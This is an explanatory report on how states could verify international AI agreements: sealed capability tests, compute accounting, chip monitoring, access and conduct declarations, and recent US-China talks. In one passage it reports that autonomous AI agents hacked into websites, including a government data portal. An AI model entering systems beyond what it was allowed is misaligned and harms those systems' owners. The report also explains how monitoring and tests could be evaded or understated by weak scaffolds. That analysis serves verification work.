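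3. The machine runs the test within the agreed budget and scores it automatically.
4. It releases one answer, such as whether the model solved at least 20% of the tasks, and erases everything else.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this idea. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that it doesn't show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Cryptography can limit what the record of a well-designed procedure reveals, but only under stated assumptions, which here would include that the hardware works as claimed.

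Repeated yes-or-no questions would also reveal the score, because each answer can halve the range in which it might lie. Seven answers are enough to locate it to within one percentage point. That may be harmless if the state is declaring its curve anyway. Separate answers for each kind of target would be much more sensitive, because a rival could learn from them which of its own systems were most at risk.

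A more serious limitation is that a sealed test confirms C(m, e) only for the scaffold the state supplied. If that scaffold was poor, the machine would certify a low score, and the inspectors could not read the logs that might have revealed the problem. Software inside the machine could search the logs for refusals and crashes and report only how many it found. It would detect these failures more easily than a scaffold that runs properly but draws out little of the model's capability. The international network recommends checking such software against human judgements on a sample of runs, which the two sides could do beforehand with an open-weight model.

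The inspectors could also bring their own scaffold, run it on the sealed weights, and count whichever result was higher. The state would then gain less from running a weak test, and neither side would have to show the other its methods. But the inspectors would be loading their offensive tools onto a machine that their rival had helped to build, so they might also hold back their best ones.

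## What could states declare in place of a capability level?

Even a well-run sealed test confirms a score only for the system that went into the machine. States could instead declare facts that stay true when somebody later finds a better way to use a model. There are six main candidates:

| Subject | Example of a declaration |
|---|---|
| Training computation | "We trained this model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations at these two sites." |
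| Models and weights held | "We hold these 14 models, with these fingerprints." |
| Inference hardware and its use | "We run models on 200,000 chips at these sites, for these purposes." |
| Access | "Forty organisations may use the version that doesn't refuse requests." |
| Tests and safeguards | "Outside testers had the model for 20 working days before release." |
| Conduct | "We have not used AI agents against hospitals, and we report incidents within a day." |

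A new scaffold would not make any of these statements false, but it could make some of them much less reassuring.

### Training computation

The size of a training run is a tempting thing to declare because it is a physical quantity. Roughly,

F = N × t × p × u

where F is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of chips, t the running time in seconds, p the operations a chip can perform each second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, F is about 3 × 10²⁵. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵.

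An early survey by Wasil and colleagues covers ten verification methods. Five need little or no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and records of large payments. Three require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or developers' offices, and two require chips that report their own location or unauthorised use. They also describe how a state might escape detection. It could bury a data centre and pump the heat into a lake, put one inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, or buy chips through shell companies. They warn that coarse electricity measurements may reveal only large violations.

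In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips to searching for hidden buildings, because the chips' supply chain is narrow. Inspectors with permission to enter could immediately count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. Future chips might prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 1,500 km from the server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

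Knowing where the chips are does not show what they did. To find that out, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, which could work as follows:

1. The data centre keeps a register of the work its chips perform.
2. Inspectors choose some entries and re-run part of that work in another data centre that both sides trust.
3. If the results match, the inspectors subtract the confirmed chip-hours from the total available. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run.

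Random checks work well against a large fraud. If a state falsified 1% of its entries, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false entry.

A verified figure for training computation would still cover only how the weights were produced. A state could fine-tune the model the next day, or build a better scaffold, without affecting the declaration. Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

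### Six ways to watch a data centre

Baker and colleagues work out in more detail how inspectors could check what large numbers of chips are doing. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | States must trust the chips' makers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
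| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept the data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers check whether the declared work accounts for it | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
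| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, networks and communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all of them to be sure of hiding a violation. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure progress substantially. Their working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, is based on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis.

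Some parts are available now. Inspectors can visit buildings and interview staff, and intelligence agencies already watch other countries' industries. Some commercial AI chips can also run approved code in an isolated area, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Engineers still have to develop suitable network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and data centres that both rivals can trust. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed this type of hardware as an open problem.

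Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and awarded $83 million in one 2016 case. But these programmes are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret training project with 500 staff would have a 99% chance of exposure that year, compared with 5% for a team of five improving a scaffold. The 1% rate is invented, and a state could lower it by threatening its staff, but the small team would still be far harder to catch.

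### Models and weights held

A state could also list its models, much as it lists its nuclear material. Inspectors could check an entry by comparing fingerprints, as described earlier, but they would struggle to show that the list was complete. A set of weights fits on a few storage drives and gives off no radiation, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file.

Training records offer some indirect help. If a state trained a large model itself, the run should appear in its declared computation, so inspectors can compare the two declarations. The comparison would not reveal a stolen model or most fine-tuned versions.

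Open-weight models weaken a list of holdings even further. A state could truthfully declare that it held no capable model and download one the next day. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag and the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had found for leading models describe the same trend, the two models' time horizons would be roughly 36% to 55% of the frontier's.

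The lag in particular skills can also be larger than the average. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview built almost 40 times as many working exploits as the open-weight GLM-5.1. A state with only open-weight models might therefore be months behind at finding flaws and further behind at exploiting them. Still, a six-month declaration could expire at about the time anyone could download a model as capable as the one it described.

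Publishing a model's weights undermines other declarations too. The maker can no longer say who has access, and any user with the necessary skill can train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But governments don't have to rely on the maker's test results, because they can download the model and test it themselves. For open-weight models, a jointly maintained list of test results would probably be more useful than separate national inventories.

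### How much would chip monitoring catch?

Even a state that can download its models needs chips to run them. It could declare where it runs models, on how many chips and for what purposes. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring inference is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors have to know about every copy of a model in use. They suggest keeping the weights inside a very secure data centre and monitoring it closely, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

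To see what chip monitoring might detect, take a data centre with 10,000 chips, which provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose again that one chip processes 1,000 tokens a second.

| Activity | Chip-hours | Share of the data centre's monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Improving an agent on the budget used by Wei and colleagues | 8 | 0.0001% |
| 100 attempted attacks at 50 million tokens each | about 1,400 | 0.02% |
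| 1,000 attempted attacks at 500 million tokens each | about 139,000 | 1.9% |
| $1 million of fine-tuning, at Wei and colleagues' rental price | about 222,000 | 3% |
| Training on 2,000 chips for two months | 2,880,000 | 40% |

The two-month training run is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues cover, since they exclude smaller projects to avoid intruding on them. The million-dollar fine-tuning project uses about a thirteenth as much computing as that run, and a single eight-chip server could make the 100 shorter attacks in about a week.

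Inspectors inside the data centre could set a lower threshold. If they could account for 99% of its chip-hours, they would notice a gap if the state left the 1,000 long attacks out of its records, but not if it left out the 100 shorter ones. Even the long attacks would be hard to detect across a country with a million chips, where they would make up only 0.02% of the monthly total. Eight chip-hours of fine-tuning would be too little to detect, and a programmer can write a better scaffold without using an AI chip.

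A state could also declare all the chip-hours it used for the attacks as ordinary inference. An agent breaking into a network reads text, writes text and runs commands, just as an agent fixing software does. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption and similar measurements if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. The inspectors would probably have to read the agent's prompts and outputs, and Daley's argument that monitoring exposes exploitable secrets applies especially strongly to those.

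Restricting the connections between chips would not solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can pass in and out of small groups of, for example, 128 chips. The groups could then serve text to users but could not efficiently combine for a large training run. However, a cyber agent needs little more than text, and 128 chips provide 3,072 chip-hours in a day, enough to repeat the eight-hour experiment by Wei and colleagues 384 times.

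Requiring a state to declare only the chips on its own territory would leave another gap, because it could rent chips abroad without making a false declaration. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department acted on 16 November to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

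Chip monitoring could therefore be good at detecting the training of a new frontier model, and it might catch a sustained campaign of attacks if the records were precise enough. But it would miss most of the work that improves a finished model. Iran's negotiating partners could estimate its breakout time from the number of centrifuges it had, but nobody can use a chip count to estimate how long a state would need to make an existing agent dangerous.

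### Who has access

States could declare who may use each version of a model. Inspectors could compare this declaration with account records and logs, interview the staff who approve users, and try to obtain the restricted version without permission. Companies already keep some of the necessary lists for programmes such as Project Glasswing, but foreign inspectors have no right to see them.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on Cybench after account verification, which suggests that the version of a model people can use matters as much as who has access. A state that declared only "access for registered users" would not disclose whether those users had the version that refuses most requests.

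A declaration of access helps show who could benefit if somebody later finds a better scaffold. The provider can then suspend some users or watch them more closely. This does little to reassure a rival if the approved users include the declaring state's own cyber service, which may be the group the rival worries about most. Account records also won't reliably reveal shared logins, and they don't cover what a thief does with stolen weights.

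### Tests and safeguards carried out

A state could declare its process, including how long testers worked on a model, which safeguards it added and who reviewed the results. Auditors could examine the records, interview the testers and, if the chips were secure enough, confirm that the tested weights matched those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is at an early stage, so solving these security problems would not make the tests effective.

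The United States is trying something similar with its own companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, gives deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic under an accord they have signed with the White House. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety. Each is also to announce by then how it will introduce internal controls to prevent models from unexpectedly accessing digital or technical systems. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent board committee is to meet and review compliance.

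All of these steps are easier to confirm than a capability level, because a company has either hired an auditor by the deadline or not. But an auditor can still miss the best way to elicit a model's abilities. The accord is also between companies and their own government, and Mediafax mentions no role for inspectors from another state.

Later elicitation does not change the fact that a test took place, but it may show that the safeguards were inadequate. A state could declare that it will repeat its tests when methods improve, so that the record at least includes tests using the new methods. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models to refuse to violate international agreements, and think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 systems. Such a safeguard would last only as long as whoever held the weights wanted to keep it.

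### Conduct and incidents

States could also declare how they will use their capabilities instead of how capable they are. They might promise not to attack hospitals or power grids, and to report any case in which one of their AI agents enters a foreign system without permission. A better scaffold would not change whether a state had broken these promises, though it would make a violation more damaging.

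The evidence for checking such a promise mostly lies with the victims. They can examine their logs and compare their findings with the incidents the other state has reported. Suppose a state reports 20 incidents, its neighbours independently discover 15, and 10 appear on both lists. A standard statistical estimate of the total is then

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 incidents, so about five would be missing from both. The method assumes that the two sides discover incidents independently and that no incident is harder to find than another. A well-hidden attack is likely to be missing from both lists, so the true total could be higher.

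Identifying the attacker can also be hard, because an attack routed through another country's computers may point to the wrong government. Even a state that wants to be honest may not know what AI agents in its country have done. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government could sincerely declare that no system in its country had entered a foreign network, then learn otherwise from the victim.

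A declaration of conduct also gives little warning. If a state breaks a promise not to attack hospitals, the first evidence may be that a hospital's computers have stopped working. With a limit on training computation, others may have weeks to respond to a breach before the new model is ready.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names the chairs as Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

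Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to accelerate work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are almost identical apart from the American preference for "super intelligence" over "AI". Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round by or in November, and the incident channel. The quoted passages don't define an incident, require either side to report one, or provide a way to check what the other side says.

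Those omissions would matter in a crisis. An investor interviewed for the Straits Times article asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, thinks the channel could help but sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

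Bessent set out a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. If they do, each will find it easier to judge the other's claims about testing. But sharing methods would not give either country the right to inspect the other's models.

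After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's less specific account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen found no explanation of how anyone would monitor compliance.

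UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on 27 November and again prepared under the trade mechanism. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
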